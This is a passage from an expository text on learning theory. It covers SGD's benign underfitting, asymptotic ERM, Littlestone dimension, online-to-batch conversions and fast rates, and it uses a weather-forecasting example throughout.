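3. The second term also has a kink, where one of the permitted slopes points along a recorded instrument, whatever the current example is. The learner's step lowers that instrument's coordinate from 0 to −η.
4. The choice of instrument did not depend on later days. Since instruments rarely work, this one will almost certainly not work again in the sample, so no later gradient reverses the step.

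After n rounds, about n coordinates equal −η. With the usual η = 1/√n, the vector has length about 1. The instruments whose coordinates moved after day s were all working on day s, so the final vector's loss on that day is about √((n − s)/n), or about 1 on day 1. Its training error, the average of these losses over the whole sample, is about 0.67. The same calculation gives about 0.23 for the averaged vector, which the conversion outputs. The learner began at w = 0, which has a training error of zero.

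This is consistent with the regret bound. The learner used wₜ on example t before taking the steps that raised the loss on that example, so its average loss during the run was close to zero. Progressive validation uses this average, which estimates the risk correctly. The training error averages over the same examples, but it evaluates the final vector, after the learner's later steps have raised the losses on them.

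The problem is odd because almost any vector would do well on new data, so there is very little to learn. It still refutes the claim that SGD always works by approximately minimising a penalised training error. The zero vector has both a lower training error and a smaller length than SGD's output, so no value of λ makes that output a near-minimiser.

It also refutes half of the remark about shared mechanisms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had themselves proved in 2010 that the expected generalisation gap equals the average effect of replacing a training example on the loss for that example, so a constant gap means that SGD is not stable in this sense. The regret proof for follow the regularised leader relies on a different kind of stability, in which consecutive vectors are close together. SGD has that kind because its steps are small. But if one early example changes, the learner records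 different instruments, and all its later steps may go in different directions.

With convex losses, the training error of SGD's output may be far above its risk, but Koren and colleagues prove that in expectation it is at most order 1/√n below the risk. Their proof uses regularised ERM, whose expected risk, by the stability argument, exceeds the lowest training error by at most order 1/√n. No vector has lower risk than w⋆, so in expectation the lowest training error cannot be far below the lowest risk, even in problems where the vector that attains it has high risk. The bound for SGD follows because its output has at least the lowest training error and nearly the lowest risk.

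The learner can also achieve low risk without high training error. Koren and colleagues show that the excess risk and the gap are both of order 1/√n if the learner draws each of its n examples at random from the sample, with replacement, and gives earlier vectors more weight in the average. The kinks matter too, because if the losses are smooth, meaning that their slopes change gradually, a 2016 result by Moritz Hardt, Ben Recht and Yoram Singer implies that one-pass SGD is stable and has a small gap.

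### How many dimensions it takes

The original construction needs at least 2^(4n log n) coordinates, because an event that is unlikely on any one example must occur on many examples in a row at some coordinate. For 100 examples, this is more than 10⁵⁰⁰ coordinates. Matan Schliserman, Uri Sherman and Tomer Koren reduced the number to order n² in 2024. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, then reduced it to order n log n, or fewer than a million coordinates for 100 examples.

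They replaced the instruments with Feldman's directions. Each example is again a random set of directions that w should avoid, but a given direction now belongs to the set with probability of order 1/n² instead of 1/2. The learner stays at zero for the first n/16 rounds, then moves towards a direction that belongs to every set seen so far. This direction is almost certainly absent from the remaining sets, so the remaining examples don't stop the learner from moving towards it. The learner ends up with high loss on about a sixteenth of the sample, which is enough for a constant training error.

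A given direction belongs to all of the first n/16 sets with probability about n^(−n/8), so the problem needs roughly n^(n/8) directions. The number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so on the order of n log n dimensions are enough. Vansover-Hager and colleagues note that this is nearly the smallest number that works, because a constant gap can occur only if uniform convergence fails. Their theorem also holds whichever slope the algorithm uses at a kink.

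### Must a good learner fit its sample?

In classes with uniform convergence, a proper learner cannot underfit in this way. Suppose that every hypothesis in H has a training error within s of its risk, and that a proper learner outputs ĥ with excess risk at most ε. Let g be the hypothesis with the lowest training error. Then

L̂(ĥ) ≤ L(ĥ) + s ≤ L(h⋆) + ε + s ≤ L(g) + ε + s ≤ L̂(g) + ε + 2s.

The third inequality holds because h⋆ has the lowest risk in the class. The training error of ĥ is therefore within ε + 2s of the minimum, so the learner is an approximate ERM whatever its method.

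Hedge's averaged forecast may lie outside H, but its training error is probably still close to the lowest in H. The forecast's risk is a weighted average of the risks of the 1,000 rain rules, and its training error is the same weighted average of their training errors. If each rule's training error is within s of its risk, the forecast's is too. After 20,000 days, the bound on Hedge's excess risk was 0.032 and 2s was 0.033, so the forecast's training error is very probably within 0.065 of the lowest in H.

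For yes/no classes of finite VC dimension, then, the difference between ERM and these online learners is procedural. The online learner's output has low training error, but neither the algorithm nor the proof of its guarantee refers to that error. Deriving the low risk from the low training error and uniform convergence would be circular, because the derivation above obtained the low training error from the low risk.

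An improper learner can meet the agnostic PAC guarantee without minimising training error at all. Suppose the weather service trains any agnostic PAC learner on n mornings, no two with the same measurements. It then changes the predictor only on those mornings, so that it gets each one wrong. The training error is now 100%. But if the measurements vary continuously, a new morning will almost never match an old one, so the risk has not changed.

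The trick would be harmful if the same measurements kept recurring, and an agnostic PAC learner has to work for every distribution. The service can avoid this harm by altering the predictor only if no x appears twice in the sample. Suppose the sample is split into two halves. If the points in one half have total probability above q, the chance that the other half avoids all of them is at most (1 − q)^(n/2), which is at most e^(−qn/2). Applying this bound to both halves with q = (2/n)·ln(2/δ) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, either some x repeats and the predictor is left unchanged, or the altered points have total probability at most 2q. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the alteration adds at most 0.0015 to the risk.

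*Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, applies the same check to a proper learner. In its example, a hypothesis is a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, and it has loss 1 if the next number falls in the set. The empty set is best. The learner outputs the empty set if its sample contains a repeated number, and otherwise it outputs the sample itself, which has the highest possible training error. Its risk still tends to the minimum for every distribution. This does not conflict with the derivation above, because the class does not have uniform convergence.

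Both examples take a good predictor found by an ordinary learner and deliberately raise its training error. The altered predictor is good only because the original was, and nobody would use it. The examples therefore support only the fairly weak conclusion that low training error is not logically necessary for low risk. Benign underfitting is more telling because it occurs in a standard algorithm, whose output is not altered afterwards and stays within the class.

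### What remains true without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked how far the link between learning and fitting holds in general. They distinguished three properties, each required to hold for every distribution D as n grows. A rule is consistent if its expected excess risk tends to zero at a rate that does not depend on D. It generalises if the expected size of its generalisation gap tends to zero. It is an asymptotic ERM if its expected training error approaches the lowest in the class.

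Every consistent rule that generalises is provably an asymptotic ERM. The main step of the proof is to show that if any consistent rule exists, the lowest training error is close to the lowest risk. The proof treats the sample itself as a distribution.

1. Draw k examples at random from the sample, with k so much smaller than √n that repeats are unlikely, and run the consistent rule on them.
2. Without repeats, these are k independent draws from D, so the resulting hypothesis has nearly the lowest risk.
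3. They are also k independent draws from the distribution that gives each of the n training examples equal probability. Risk under that distribution is just training error on the full sample. A consistent rule succeeds for every distribution, so the hypothesis has nearly the lowest training error as well.
4. The other n − k examples played no part in choosing the hypothesis, so its training error is close to its risk.

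The lowest training error is therefore close to the lowest risk. A consistent rule has risk close to both, and if it also generalises, its training error is close to both as well.

Similar reasoning shows that, when a problem is learnable, any two of the three properties imply the third. But each of them can occur alone:

| Rule | Asymptotic ERM | Consistent | Generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised ERM on convex problems | yes | yes | yes |
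| An unlucky ERM with missing readings | yes | no | no |
| One-pass SGD on convex problems | no | yes | no |
| A rule that ignores its data | no | no | yes |

A defender of ERM can still cite the same work's theorem that any consistent rule can be turned into a consistent asymptotic ERM. So whenever a problem is learnable, some rule that nearly minimises training error learns it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that one must sometimes look beyond ERM, but not beyond asymptotic ERMs.

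The conversion runs the original rule on √n of the n examples and ignores the rest. The new rule is still consistent, because √n also grows without limit. It generalises, because nearly all of the sample is now fresh test data. By the previous theorem, it is therefore an asymptotic ERM.

With B = L = 1, losses between 0 and 1, and 10,000 examples, the converted rule runs one-pass SGD on 100 of the examples, so its expected excess risk is at most 0.1. Those 100 examples are 1% of the sample, so they add at most 0.01 to its expected training error. By the stability bound, the lowest training error is on average at most 0.028 below the lowest risk. The converted rule's expected training error is therefore within about 0.14 of the minimum. The rule never used the other 99% of the examples, and it fits them as a by-product of its low risk.

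The conversion also raises the bound on excess risk from 0.01 to 0.1, and getting back to 0.01 would take 100 million examples. The general theorem gives an even weaker guarantee. For a rule whose excess risk falls like 1/√n, it bounds the gap between the converted rule's training error and the lowest training error by roughly 3n^(−1/8), which falls to 0.1 only at about 656 billion examples.

The theorem also doesn't specify which near-minimiser to choose. For yes/no classes of finite VC dimension this hardly matters, since every asymptotic ERM is consistent. In convex problems some near-minimisers are good and others are bad, and getting closer to the minimum can make the result worse, as in the problem of Burla and Livni. The converted rule outputs a good predictor only because the original rule already did. For someone without a consistent rule to start from, the theorem shows only that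 a suitable near-minimiser exists.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable exactly when it has a stable asymptotic ERM, so the search for a learning rule can be limited to rules of this kind. A rule is stable if replacing one training example changes the loss at any point by an amount that, averaged over all n positions, vanishes as n grows. For convex problems, the squared-length penalty provides such a rule. They also describe a single randomised rule that works for every learnable problem, but they call it highly impractical.

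## Which hypothesis classes can be learned this way?

Hedge's regret bound gives no guarantee for an infinite class, and online gradient descent needs convex losses, so neither applies to the pressure thresholds ("rain if the pressure is below a") under the 0–1 loss. For classes of yes/no predictors of any size, the Littlestone dimension determines whether sublinear regret is possible, just as the VC dimension determines whether PAC learning is possible. The Littlestone dimension can be infinite even when the VC dimension is 1.

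### The Littlestone dimension

The VC dimension concerns a fixed set of points. An online opponent can choose each day's point after seeing the earlier answers, so the corresponding definition uses a tree. In this example for pressure thresholds, the pressure on day 2 depends on the weather on day 1:

| Pressure on day 1 | Weather on day 1 | Pressure on day 2 | Weather on day 2 | A threshold that fits |
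|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | rain | 1,010 | rain | 1,015 |
| 1,000 | rain | 1,010 | dry | 1,005 |
| 1,000 | dry | 990 | rain | 995 |
| 1,000 | dry | 990 | dry | 985 |

Each row is one branch of the tree. A class shatters a tree if, for every branch, some hypothesis in the class gives all the answers along it. The thresholds therefore shatter this tree of depth 2. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters trees of every depth.

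Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, point out that the Littlestone dimension reduces to the VC dimension if all points at the same depth of the tree must be equal. The Littlestone dimension is therefore at least as large as the VC dimension. For a class of N hypotheses, it is at most log₂ N, because each branch of the tree needs a different hypothesis. It is therefore at most nine for the 1,000 rain rules.

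Nick Littlestone showed in 1988 that the dimension d is the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee in the realisable case. An opponent can force d mistakes by walking down a shattered tree of depth d and declaring every forecast wrong, because every branch has a hypothesis that fits it.

Littlestone's "standard optimal algorithm" never makes more than d mistakes. It keeps the hypotheses that fit all the answers so far. When a new point arrives, it splits them into those that predict yes and those that predict no, and follows the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the whole set has dimension k, the two groups cannot both have dimension k, because joining their trees under the new point would give a tree of depth k + 1. So each mistake leaves a group with a lower dimension, which can happen at most d times.

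An infinite class can have a small dimension. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many weather stations is faulty, and the learner must say whether each incoming report comes from the faulty station. The algorithm answers "no" until its first mistake, which identifies the faulty station. This class has dimension 1.

### From infinitely many hypotheses to finitely many experts

In the agnostic case, the standard optimal algorithm breaks down because the answers may soon rule out every hypothesis. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009), solve this by running many copies of it as experts for Hedge:

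1. For every set of at most d rounds out of n, create one expert.
2. The expert runs the standard optimal algorithm on the points x₁, x₂, … but never uses the true answers. In the rounds that belong to its set, it reverses the algorithm's forecast. In all other rounds, it keeps the forecast.
3. After each round, the expert updates its copy of the algorithm as if its own forecast had been the true answer.

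If all the answers came from a hypothesis h in the class, the standard optimal algorithm would err in at most d rounds. The expert that reverses the algorithm's forecast in exactly those rounds predicts the same as h throughout. So for any sequence of points, each of the infinitely many hypotheses has an expert that matches it.

There are at most roughly n^d experts, so Hedge's regret is at most about √(n·d·ln n/2). For the class with one faulty station, n + 1 experts are enough. One always predicts "no", and each of the others predicts as if the station reporting in a particular round is the faulty one. Over 10,000 reports, the regret is at most 215. The learner's forecast in round t is defined for every possible xₜ, so the online-to-batch conversion applies. If the reports are i.i.d., the conversion gives an expected excess risk of at most 0.022.

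Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee regret below √(dn/8). The opponent starts at the root of a shattered tree of depth d. It presents each point for n/d rounds, tossing a coin for every answer, then moves down the branch that matches the more common answer. Every learner has an expected loss of n/2, as in the coin-toss bound for two rules. Some hypothesis gives the majority answer at all d points, so its expected loss is lower by at least √(dn/8).

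In *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) closed the gap of order √(ln n) between the two bounds by proving that the optimal regret is of order √(dn). Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence*, note that this proof needs a technical condition on the class, and that it remained open whether the result holds without it.

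The learner does much better if the wrong answers are random. Suppose some hypothesis in the class is correct, but each answer the learner sees is wrong with probability up to 25%, independently of the others. Ben-David and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes, counted against the correct answers. For the faulty station and 10,000 reports, the bound is 69 mistakes, even though up to about 2,500 of the answers the learner sees may be wrong.

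### Thresholds on the unit interval

If pressure is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the class contains every threshold a in that range, an opponent can use binary search. It starts with x₁ = 1/2 and tosses a fair coin for the answer. If the answer is rain, a must be above 1/2, and the next point is 3/4. If it is dry, the next point is 1/4. The opponent continues this way, always choosing the midpoint of the interval of thresholds that fit all the answers so far.

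After n rounds, this interval has length 2⁻ⁿ, and any threshold inside it fits all n answers. But each answer was a coin toss, so every learner has an expected loss of n/2, and its expected regret is linear in n. The same argument works for any class of infinite Littlestone dimension, because such a class shatters trees of every depth.

Yet the VC dimension of the thresholds is 1, so ERM learns them from i.i.d. data. Suppose some threshold is perfect and the learner always uses any threshold that fits the earlier days. It can err only if the new point falls between the highest rainy reading so far and the lowest dry one. The opponent using binary search puts every point in that gap. If the points are i.i.d., the t-th point falls there with probability at most 2/t, because it must be the closest to the true threshold, on its side, of the first t points. Over 10,000 days, the learner therefore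 makes fewer than 20 mistakes in expectation.

The direct online route covers fewer binary hypothesis classes than ERM does, because finite Littlestone dimension implies finite VC dimension, but the converse is false.

The failure relies on thresholds of unlimited precision. If a barometer has 1,000 possible readings, there are 1,001 distinguishable thresholds and the Littlestone dimension is nine. Even with 64-bit readings, the opponent runs out of midpoints after about 64 rounds, and Hedge's regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 471. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) gives the exact Littlestone dimension of thresholds. For intervals, it proves a lower bound that matches exact computation for up to 70 points.

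A margin also stops the binary search. Linear classifiers include thresholds as a special case, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Ben-David and colleagues therefore count a competing classifier's prediction as a mistake if it is wrong or if the example lies within μ of that classifier's boundary. For vectors of length at most 1, the corresponding dimension is 1/μ². With μ = 0.1 and a million examples, the learner makes at most about 26,300 more mistakes in expectation than the best competing classifier does under this stricter count, or 2.6% of the examples.

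The Littlestone dimension matters even without an opponent. UBC's *Grab bag* (2023), a set of lecture slides, covers the dimension's connection with differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one training example barely changes the distribution of a learning algorithm's output. For yes/no classes, private PAC learning is possible exactly when online learning is. So no private algorithm can learn the thresholds on [0, 1], even from i.i.d. data.

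### Using unlabelled points

The conversion needs low regret only on i.i.d. data, so the learner does not have to handle an adversary that picks points by binary search to force mistakes. If the learner has some unlabelled points, it can use them to replace the infinite class with a finite one before it starts.

Suppose the weather service has 1,000 old pressure readings with no record of the weather. The readings divide the unit interval into 1,001 pieces. Two thresholds in the same piece give identical forecasts for all 1,000 readings, so the service keeps one threshold from each piece. It then runs Hedge with these 1,001 thresholds on 10,000 fresh labelled days. The regret is at most 186, so the expected average risk of Hedge's hypotheses is at most 0.019 above the risk of the best of these thresholds.

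The best threshold a⋆ may not be among the representatives, but it disagrees with the representative of its piece only on pressures between them, where none of the 1,000 readings lies. If the interval between them has probability above q, then an interval of probability q next to a⋆, on one side or the other, contains no readings. This happens with probability at most 2(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. So, with probability at least 95%, a⋆ and the representative disagree on at most 0.37% of days. The total excess risk is then at most 0.023 in expectation over the labelled days.

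The same method works for every class of finite VC dimension d. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of ways in which such a class can label m points to

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For d = 1 and m = 1,000 this is 1,001, the number of pieces above. For rectangles in the plane, d = 4 and the limit is about 42 billion. Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds is still at most 350, because it depends only on the logarithm of this number.

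The proof again needs a uniform convergence argument here. It must show that hypotheses which agree on all m unlabelled points rarely disagree elsewhere. This must hold for every hypothesis that agrees with h⋆, the best one in the class, on those points. Proving it for one fixed pair is not enough, because the representative depends on the points.

This is the same as the realisable guarantee for ERM. If we treat the outputs of h⋆ as the correct labels, the representative has zero training error on the m points, and its risk is the probability that it disagrees with h⋆. For a class of VC dimension d, this risk is at most of order (d ln m + ln(1/δ))/m. Finding the representatives also means fitting hypotheses to invented labels, which is what ERM does.

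However, the proof uses uniform convergence only for disagreements between hypotheses, not for errors on real labels. The resulting term in the bound shrinks roughly like 1/m, much faster than 1/√n. In the threshold example, this term is 0.0037 of the total 0.023, and the rest comes from Hedge's regret.

### Weaker opponents

Binary search works only if the opponent can place each point exactly where it wants after seeing the earlier answers. Several models limit this power without assuming i.i.d. data.

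In the transductive model, the opponent announces all n points before the first round but can still choose the labels freely. The learner can list every way in which the class labels these points and run Hedge on the list. For thresholds and 10,000 points, there are at most 10,001 labellings, so the regret is at most 215. This doesn't require uniform convergence, because the list contains every labelling the class can produce on the announced points.

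In the realisable case, a learner that follows the majority of the remaining labellings makes at most 13 mistakes on those 10,000 points. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* cites a general theorem that the optimal number of mistakes on n points is n if the VC dimension is infinite, of order ln n if only the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and bounded if both are finite.

If the learner may also choose the order of the points, one mistake is enough for thresholds. The learner goes from the lowest pressure to the highest, forecasting rain until it is wrong and dry weather after that. Sally Goldman and Robert Sloan showed that two mistakes are enough for boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

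With **smoothed data**, the opponent chooses a probability distribution for each point but may not concentrate it too much. Suppose the density on [0, 1] never exceeds 100, and the learner divides the interval into a million equal cells and keeps one threshold per cell. Each cell has probability at most 1/10,000 in any round, so over 10,000 rounds it receives at most one point on average. A union bound over the cells, which is again a small uniform argument, shows that the probability that no cell receives more than ten points is about 99% or higher. Replacing the best threshold by the one kept in its cell then adds at most ten mistakes, and Hedge's regret on the million thresholds is at most 263.

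**Simulatable processes.** Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (*Learning with Simulators*, 2026) allow any dependence between the points, such as that between pressure readings on successive days. The learner has a simulator that produces independent runs of the whole process, and a function in the class, chosen before the points, determines the labels. For any class of VC dimension d, they prove expected regret of order d ln n + dn/N with N runs from an exact simulator. An inaccurate simulator adds further terms.

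A process that always converges to the same threshold does not prevent learning here, because simulated runs converge there too and reveal the threshold in advance. A supply of unlabelled i.i.d. points is the simplest such simulator. The algorithm uses ERM as a subroutine, but ERM alone can fail because it does not use the simulator.

Voitovych and colleagues prove that in the agnostic case, where the labelling function can lie outside the class, regret can be linear even for some classes of VC dimension 1 if the simulator provides only complete runs. If it can instead continue from the readings observed so far, as a weather model can, regret of order √(dn) is possible.

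A single algorithm also achieves sublinear regret on every process that a computer can sample within a given polynomial time, provided the labelling function belongs to the hypothesis class. The algorithm does not require the process as an input. Polynomial-time sampling is a much weaker assumption than independence, but the average regret can fall slowly for complicated processes.

### Does low regret require uniform convergence?

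The conversion can succeed where uniform convergence fails. In the convex problem with missing readings, uniform convergence fails, but online gradient descent still has regret of at most √n on every sequence. So the statement in *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (Lugosi and Neu, 2023) that low regret against the best hypothesis "has been shown to require uniform convergence" does not hold in general.

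The cited result is narrower. *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2015) proves that regret bounds and bounds on martingales imply each other, mainly for linear losses and the absolute loss. Its simplest example uses gradient descent, and a version of it shows how uniform convergence follows from low regret.

Let a vector w of length at most 1 have loss ⟨w, z⟩ on an example z, and let the n training examples z₁, …, zₙ be i.i.d. with length at most 1. Let vₜ be zₜ minus its expected value. For each w, training error minus risk is the average of ⟨w, vₜ⟩ over the n examples. The largest absolute value of this gap over all w is ‖Σ vₜ‖/n.

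Now imagine running gradient descent on the linear losses ⟨w, vₜ⟩. The vectors vₜ have length at most 2, so the regret is at most 2√n. The best fixed vector points directly away from Σ vₜ and has total loss −‖Σ vₜ‖. Therefore

‖Σ vₜ‖ ≤ 2√n − Σ ⟨wₜ, vₜ⟩.

The last sum has expected value zero because wₜ does not depend on example t. The expected largest gap is therefore at most 2/√n, so uniform convergence holds in any number of dimensions.

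The argument subtracts each hypothesis's risk from its loss, and here the result is still linear in w. If the loss is only convex, the difference may not be convex, and then the regret bound for gradient descent doesn't apply. In the problem with missing readings, the bad vector e_j has zero loss in every round but a risk of 1/2. After the subtraction its total loss is −n/2, while any online learner's expected total is zero. So no learner can have low regret on the altered losses, even though low regret is easy to achieve on the original ones.

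The remark is correct for yes/no labels. Suppose the points are i.i.d. and the labels are fair coin tosses. Every learner then has an expected loss of n/2 over n rounds, so its expected regret is n/2 minus the expected loss of the best hypothesis in hindsight. Dividing this difference by n gives the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. If regret is sublinear on every sequence, this complexity must tend to zero, and uniform convergence follows.

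Low regret on every sequence implies an even stronger property, the adversarial law of large numbers. In Alon and colleagues' sampling game, an opponent presents items one at a time and a sampler decides which to keep. The opponent sees each decision before choosing the next item. A class satisfies the law if, with high probability, a sample whose size doesn't depend on the sequence's length represents the frequency of every set in the class. Alon and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds satisfy the ordinary law of large numbers but not the adversarial one.

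The equivalence depends on the loss even in ordinary prediction. *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) recounts that, under the absolute loss, the best possible regret is within a factor of 2 of the counterpart of Rademacher complexity for adaptively chosen points. Under the squared loss, regret can grow much more slowly than this complexity, so *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions* (2015) introduces a corrected measure.

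It also breaks down in classification with infinitely many labels. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for any number of labels, sublinear regret is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. With more than two labels, an expert cannot correct a wrong forecast by reversing it. Each expert instead receives the true label after the rounds in its set, as in the flood register example. This adds at most d mistakes, so the total regret is at most d + √(n·d·ln(en/d)/2). The flood register's class has Littlestone dimension 1, yet with infinitely many postcodes it satisfies neither the ordinary nor the adversarial law of large numbers.

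## How do the two routes compare in data and computation?

The conversion bounds excess risk by average regret. If an opponent can force high regret, this bound stays high even when the data are i.i.d. and much easier to predict. Thresholds on [0, 1] are an extreme case, since an opponent can force linear regret although ERM learns quickly from i.i.d. data. Smaller gaps also occur when regret is sublinear.

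### Worst-case regret on easier data

Suppose the weather service predicts rainfall from d measurements under the squared loss (p − y)², and competes with all functions of smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives a function has. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (Liautaud, Gaillard and Wintenberger, 2026) studies a standard family of such classes. When s is below d/2, the best average regret falls as n^(−s/d), but the best excess risk falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)). For s = 1, d = 4 and a million examples, the average regret is about 0.03 and the excess risk is about 0.01, ignoring constants. Reducing the average regret to 0.01 would take 100 million examples. When s is at least d/2, the two rates are the same.

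Liautaud and colleagues still average the hypotheses of an online learner, but their proof does not use worst-case regret. They assume that y = f(x) + noise, where f belongs to the class and the noise has mean zero. The learner uses an approximation g of f, built from finitely many wavelets (short waves of different widths). On a single example, the losses of g and f differ by

(g(x) − y)² − (f(x) − y)² = (g(x) − f(x))² + 2(g(x) − f(x))(f(x) − y).

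The last term averages to zero because f(x) − y is pure noise. In the example, 10,000 wavelets can approximate f to within about 0.1, so using g instead of f adds only about 0.01 to the risk. Estimating 10,000 coefficients from a million noisy examples adds about 10,000/1,000,000, or another 0.01. An opponent who chose y could make f(x) − y correlate with the approximation error, and using g would then add about 0.1 to the risk instead of 0.01.

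The learner does not need s or the noise level as inputs. Noise can make gradients very large, so the learner limits the size of each gradient and combines versions of itself that use different limits. However, the guarantee is not agnostic, because it assumes that the true function belongs to the class.

### Fast rates from curved losses

The bounds for gradient descent and Hedge so far have fallen like 1/√n. Curved losses allow faster rates. A loss is μ-strongly convex if, at distance r from any point, it lies at least (μ/2)r² above its tangent there. In the regret proof for gradient descent, this subtracts (μ/2)‖wₜ − u‖² from the bound on each round's regret. With the shrinking learning rate ηₜ = 1/(μt), the subtracted terms cancel all the distances, which leaves

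regret ≤ (L²/2)·Σ ηₜ ≤ L²(1 + ln n)/(2μ).

Suppose the service estimates a vector w of typical readings with the loss ‖w − x‖²/2, where all the vectors have length at most 1 and every instrument works. Then μ = 1 and L = 2, so over 10,000 days the average regret is at most about 0.002. The bound BL/√n gives a weaker limit of 0.02. With the learning rate 1/t, each new w is the average of all the readings so far, which is also the ERM solution for those readings.

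The factor ln n comes from the early hypotheses. An average of t readings has an expected excess risk of at most 1/(2t), so after 10,000 days the latest hypothesis has an expected risk within 0.00005 of the best. The conversion bounds the average risk over the whole run, and the sum of 1/t over n rounds is about ln n. Averaging only the second half of the run would replace ln n with a constant, but this does not follow from a regret bound alone, which limits only the total regret over the whole run.

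The same kind of factor appears in logistic regression, where a vector w gives the probability of an answer y = ±1 and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)). Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, analyse an exponential weights learner with regret of order d·ln(Bn) against vectors of length at most B. The conversion gives an excess risk bound of order d·ln(Bn)/n. If the logistic model is correct and the ERM solution exists, ERM has excess risk of order d/n, according to *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026). For d = B = 10 and n = 10,000 examples, the two rates are about 0.012 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

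Exp-concavity, a weaker kind of curvature, is enough for fast rates over finite classes. A loss is exp-concave if exp(−α·loss) is a concave function of the forecast for some α > 0. The squared loss is exp-concave for bounded forecasts, and so is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For the 1,000 rain rules and the squared loss, Vovk's regret bound of (ln N)/2 gives an expected excess risk of at most 0.00035 after 10,000 days. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) also obtains a rate of 1/n for both losses by conversion and describes it as optimal.

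ERM cannot match this rate in the worst case. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) explain in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* that under the squared loss, every proper learner has a worst-case excess risk of at least order √(ln N/n). Suppose one rule always forecasts a 0% chance of rain, another always forecasts 100%, and it rains on 50.5% of days. After 10,000 days, ERM still picks the worse rule with probability about 16%. This mistake adds 0.01 to its risk, so its expected excess risk is about 0.0016. Averaging the two rules gives a constant forecast of 50%, which has a risk of 0.25, compared with 0.495 for the better rule. Under the squared loss, the risk of an averaged forecast is the average risk of the rules minus the variance of their forecasts, so averaging helps most when the rules disagree.

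But this comparison lets the distribution change with n. As the sample grows, the probability of rain has to move closer to 50% to keep ERM's choice uncertain. For any fixed distribution and finite class, the probability that ERM fails to pick a best rule falls exponentially with n. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that averaged conversions don't achieve this exponential rate. For example, if it rains every day, ERM picks the 100% rule after one day and has no excess risk. Exponential weights starts with a forecast of 50%, which has weight 1/n in the final average, so its excess risk is at least 1/(4n²).

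Q-aggregation achieves both rates for finite classes. It chooses weights for the rules that minimise a blend of the weighted forecast's training error and the weighted average of the rules' training errors.

### Fast rates with high probability

The high-probability version of the conversion adds two deviation terms of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 days and δ = 0.05, each is about 0.014, about 40 times the fast-rate bound of 0.00035. The guarantee is therefore of order 1/√n again.

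A better proof cannot always turn a bound on expected excess risk into an equally good high-probability bound. An improper learner can have negative excess risk, so its expected excess risk can be zero even if its excess risk is +0.01 on half of all samples and −0.01 on the other half. Høgsgaard and colleagues list the plain average of exponential weights forecasts as optimal in expectation but not with high probability.

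One solution is to change how the learner computes the weights. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) does this for the log loss, but the squared loss shows the idea more simply. Instead of scoring a rule's forecast q, the learner scores the midpoint between q and its own forecast p. Under the squared loss,

((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)².

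If the learner's regret against these midpoints is at most R, its total loss exceeds the rule's by at most 2R − ½Σ(p − q)². The losses of p and q differ by at most 2|p − q| in each round, so random deviations are small when the two forecasts are close. When the forecasts are far apart, the negative term offsets the deviations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is therefore at most of order ln(N/δ)/n.

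### Where ERM needs more data than necessary

In yes/no classification, ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension, but it may use more examples than necessary. Suppose the earlier problem of recognising reports from a single faulty weather station now has 1,001 stations, the faulty one has gone silent, and the other 1,000 report equally often. After 3,000 reports, about 50 working stations will still not have reported, by chance. ERM has to choose one station as faulty, and nothing distinguishes the faulty one from these 50, so it will almost certainly choose a working station and err on 0.1% of reports. The chance that every working station has reported reaches 50% only after about 7,300 reports.

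An improper learner can answer "working" for every station, which is never wrong here. The online learner for this class gives that answer until its first mistake, and its expected error after n reports is at most 1/(n + 1) for every distribution.

In the realisable case, ERM has risk of order at most (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n for every class of VC dimension d. For some classes no proper learner can do better. Improper learners can remove the factor ln(n/d). The one-inclusion predictor of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does so in expectation:

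1. Take the n training points and the new point, and list every way in which the class labels them.
2. Join two labellings with an edge if they differ at exactly one point.
3. Give each edge a direction, without looking at the labels or at which point is new.
4. The n known labels leave at most two possible labellings. If there are two, an edge joins them, and the predictor chooses the one it points to.

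If we hide the label of each of the n + 1 points in turn, the number of wrong predictions is the number of edges that point away from the true labelling. Any set of labellings from a class of VC dimension d has at most d edges per labelling. We can therefore direct the edges so that at most d point away from each labelling. The new point is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 points, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1). For rectangles in the plane, this bound is 0.4% after 999 examples. The proof doesn't use training error or uniform convergence.

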